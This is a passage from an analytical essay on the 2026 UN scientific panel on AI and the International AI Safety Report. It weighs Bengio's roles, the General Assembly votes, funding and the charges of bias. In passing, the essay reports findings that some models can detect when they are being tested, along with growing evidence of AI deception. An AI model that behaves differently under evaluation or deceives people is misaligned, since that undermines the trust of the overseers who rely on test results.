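A government weighing a possible disaster would learn more from the range of the panel members' views than from the points they agree on. The panel could report that range, since its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements. The members had only about a month and a half to write the preliminary report. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

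### Findings or options

The co-chairs gave different accounts of the panel's role. Bengio spoke of "laying out the facts", as a science arbiter would. Ressa said the panel gives "the evidence and the options" but doesn't prescribe, which is closer to what an honest broker does.

Most of the UN panel's text supports Bengio's description. The members report, for instance, that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. They also report that some models can detect when they are being tested. The panel acts as an arbiter when it reports such findings, except that it chose the questions itself.

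The panel acts most clearly as an honest broker when it compares ways to release a model. If a company keeps a model proprietary, outsiders have no control over it. The company has the best chance of preventing misuse this way, though the panel considers even this insufficient. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a country can keep its data at home and nobody can cut off its access, but the company can do almost nothing about misuse. The panel sets out these advantages and drawbacks without telling ministers which option it prefers.

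Elsewhere the panel suggests remedies without comparing them with alternatives. To close the gap between rich and poor countries, it suggests talent programmes, national AI safety institutes, computing credits for local developers and international funds, but it does not compare these with spending the same money on clinics or schools. The members also wrote that "proactive investment is needed" for languages and cultures that AI serves badly, which is a recommendation, even if few people would object to it.

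A legislator with a bill to license large AI models would get limited help from the panel's executive summary. It shows that tests of dangerous models are unreliable and that most governments lack the staff to judge such models. It also mentions dozens of governance instruments already in use, but mainly to point out that they are fragmented and that hardly anyone measures whether they work. The panel can fairly reply that nobody can compare the effects of policies without such measurements.

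The International AI Safety Report is also mainly the work of an arbiter, since it supplies evidence that governments asked for. But about 50 of the 130 pages in its main chapters concern ways to manage risks, including safeguards, open models and making society more resilient, which brings it closer to brokering. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may be stuck with rules that don't work, and those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. It does not say which mistake is worse, so it leaves Rudner's value judgement to the governments.

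### Bengio as chair and as signatory

Bengio usually tells people when he changes roles. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the second Safety Report, he said that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, and compared it to managing nuclear risks. The interviewer noted that he said this as an AI researcher, not as chair. At the UN briefing he again spoke "as a researcher" when a journalist asked about urgency. He said he had no idea whether AI would soon take over AI research, but that his role was to warn that it could happen "and we're not ready".

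The line is harder to see in some of Bengio's other statements. In the same interview, still speaking as chair, he said that safeguards were falling behind and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". In a United Nations statement as co-chair, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Betz recommends very safe claims of this kind, and this one would be true at almost any probability of catastrophe. Bengio made it more informative by mentioning growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, but many readers will take the statement as a warning.

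There is a good case that Bengio can keep advising and advocacy apart, as Pielke did when he helped an advisory committee while arguing for a carbon tax. Bengio also does not write these reports alone, and the other members can remove anything that reflects only his opinions. He signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, yet the executive summary of the UN report he co-chaired does not mention human extinction. It refers once to possible "catastrophic outcomes", after discussing sexual deepfakes, mental health and cyberattacks.

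Audiences may still merge Bengio's roles, however carefully he separates them. In September 2026, while he was co-chair, he co-wrote, in a personal capacity, the paper on an intelligence explosion that set out urgent priorities for policymakers. A government official who had read both the paper and the panel's report would find it hard to ignore one when judging the other. Supporting climate policies made the fictional Professor Jones seem less objective, and nobody has tested whether adding "in a personal capacity" prevents this.

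Journalists also report individual members' remarks as the panel's view. On 21 September, at an event during the General Assembly, panel member Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, was asked about recent warnings such as Jacob Coxon's. She said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Hürriyet Daily News ran the resulting AFP story as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. In China, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("AI 'doomsday theory' refuted by UN experts"; 陈, 2026) retold the story.

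According to the Chinese article, Ressa complained about people who treat AI as the end of everything and also about people who treat the danger as irrelevant. Bengio only asked the audience to distinguish what scientists know from what they can reasonably infer, and said experts disagree about the inferences. No one had refuted warnings of extinction, but Bengio, who has signed one, appeared among the experts who had supposedly done so. People who play down a risk can use the panel's authority as easily as people who stress it.

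### Why his appointments prove little

Bengio signed the pause letter and the one-sentence statement before the British government chose him to chair the Safety Report. He signed the call for a prohibition before the UN panel elected him. Signing did not prevent either appointment, though it may have harmed him in other ways.

Signing could have greatly reduced his chance of leading the UN panel even though he got the job. A drop from 80% to 50%, for example, would still have left him with an even chance. He is also an unusual case, because the UN describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A junior researcher who signed the same texts might have lost an appointment without anyone hearing about it.

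The people who appointed Bengio were also unrepresentative of the public. Officials who organise a safety summit may see concern about safety as a qualification, and the 40 members of the UN panel had all applied to assess AI for governments. Signing could have raised Bengio's standing with both groups while lowering it among people who dislike regulation, much as the Great Barrington Declaration raised Bhattacharya's standing with some people and lowered it with others.

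The appointments are also not necessarily independent of each other. Kahl (2026) notes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that Britain's announcement of Bengio as chair listed his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials. Later bodies may have relied on the judgement of earlier ones, and if so, several appointments are little better as evidence than one. Kahl concedes that the public record does not show whether they did.

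The UN has better evidence in the more than 2,600 applications it received for the panel. It could check whether applicants who had signed policy demands were selected more or less often than applicants of similar standing who had not. With that many applications, there may be enough signers for a useful comparison, although Guterres also had to balance regions and sexes when choosing members.

### What governments objected to

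The General Assembly's vote on the panel's members in February 2026 was the clearest test of the panel's acceptance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

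The American representative, who had requested the vote, called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything or prescribe policy, but these limits evidently did not reassure her. Six months earlier, the Assembly had adopted by consensus the resolution creating the panel, which contained the same ban on prescribing policy. The panel had not yet met, so no recommendation from it could have changed the American position.

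Ukraine's representative had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, whom he linked to a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank. Ukraine still joined a statement, which Cyprus read for the European Union and others, welcoming the panel and calling on its members to protect their independence.

The large majority shows that a panel with no power to prescribe policy can win support from governments that distrust each other. It does not show how much of that support was due to this limit, because the Assembly never voted on a panel that could make recommendations. Some governments had other reasons to vote yes. China wanted the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a "core issue", and other developing countries hoped for more influence over AI.

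A later vote was much closer, but it is a poor measure of support for the panel. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. The draft addressed support for the panel and the Global Dialogue, among other things. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union thought the draft would prejudge a separate UN process. Norway and Switzerland voted against the draft even though they had joined the February statement welcoming the panel.

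The American position on the 2026 Safety Report is less clear. The United States is not on the published list of countries and organisations that nominated advisers, though China is. The American government may have disliked the report or stayed out for some other reason. Other governments embraced it, including Britain and India, whose ministers wrote forewords. *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page the Australian Department of Industry updated in June 2026, repeats that the report makes no specific recommendations, but still draws a policy conclusion from it, saying the findings highlight a need for developers and policymakers to adopt risk management practices.

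### Charges of bias

The panels' published critics have mostly complained about money, sources and definitions, which a rule against recommendations does nothing to fix.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, accused the UN panel of close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* identifies the panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but argues that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence. Besides Barral of Google DeepMind, the panel includes employees of Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. Members must disclose their interests, and Kahl reports that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and arranged for members to step aside from some matters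 where necessary.

The panel's rules are a weak point. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, argued that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. According to the article, governments could not agree on detailed principles for this panel, so they adopted a vague resolution. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments decide its rules on conflicts of interest and preparing reports. In February, the British representative urged the UN panel's new members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish the procedure. Doing so would probably protect their credibility better than repeating that they make no recommendations.

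Bengio's funding raises similar questions about the Safety Report, regardless of the letters he has signed. Kahl reports that the British government gave Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, citing Mila's relationship with Bengio, the report's chair. LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded, won a grant of up to £697,756 from a British research programme whose advisory board he had joined. The government says the board has no part in choosing grants, and Kahl stresses that these are questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio.

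Two critics found politics in the UN report's wording. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the report's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and so shields them from blame. The charge of erasing human responsibility is too strong, because the panel's members also write at length about the few companies that control the technology. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticises a global AI fund as the panel's "proposed response". The members had written only that financing of this kind "may help", and had credited the idea to Guterres. Pielke would have expected a reader to mistake such a mild remark for a proposal.

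The most easily checked charge, made in flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, is that the panel's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites two Anthropic pages and a post by a partner in the company's security programme. This would be a serious weakness in a body meant to be independent of the industry, though the panel warned that outsiders mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share. If the panel can't get independent evidence about a model, the best it can do is tell governments, next to each claim, that the company is the only source.
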